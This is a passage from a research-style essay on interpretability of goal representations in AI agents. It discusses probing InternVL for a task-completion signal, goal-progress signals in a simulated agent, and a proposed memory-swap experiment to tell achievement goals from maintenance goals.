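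InternVL may have no internal signal that the task is complete, or it may have one that doesn't trigger a report. Chen and colleagues do not infer an internal cause from their scores. Since InternVL is an open model, researchers could train a probe to recognise completed tasks and apply it to the episodes in which the agent carried on after finishing. If the probe detected completion in those episodes, researchers could strengthen the signal it found to test whether that makes the agent report.

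*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) describes something closer to a general progress signal in a simulated agent. The agent's expectation of reaching its next goal rises as it approaches, whichever goal that is, and the paper compares this to "goal-progress cells" in rodent brains. Unlike the cheese channels, this signal doesn't depend on the goal's content, which makes it useful for studying goal type. But a rise on the way to a goal fits both achievement and maintenance. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know whether the signal falls when something pushes the agent away from a goal it has reached, and whether the agent then goes back.

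### Where the type would be

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) propose separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. Representations with different forms, such as a utility function and a rescaled version of it, can have the same meaning.

This distinction helps explain why the experiments above reveal more about a goal's content than about its type. A cheese channel represents a place, but it doesn't specify whether the agent should reach that place, stay there or keep away. That depends on how the rest of the network uses the location, and on whether that use changes after the agent succeeds. Most of the edits changed a place, a route or a task, and the researchers didn't test whether the agent's response to the same place changed after success.

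The form of a representation can suggest the wrong type of goal. Someone reading the memory of Harland and colleagues' Mars rover during a trip to recharge would find an achievement goal, although over many trips the program maintains the rover's charge. A network could work similarly, so an observer who finds a completion signal still has to check what happens after repeated disturbances.

The networks in the blind classification experiment would be good subjects for a direct test, because they have memory and the experimenter knows their rewards. An agent there starts three steps from the platform, and a gust can later blow it back to the same spot. The observation is the same both times, but in one case the agent has already reached the platform. The test would be to swap the network's memory between these two moments:

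- A network that has learned the achievement goal should stand still if it receives the later memory at the start, although it hasn't yet reached the platform. If it receives the earlier memory after the gust, it should walk to the platform again.
- A network that has learned the maintenance goal should walk to the platform with either memory.

The memory may also contain other information, such as the time elapsed, so the experimenter should run a control that swaps memories between an early and a late moment, both before the agent reaches the platform. If the main swap changes the agent's behavior and the control swap doesn't, the network is using a record of its success. The experimenter can then swap smaller parts of the memory to find where that record is. The flag and the rail would still be the better test for separating maintenance from avoidance, which this test would not do.
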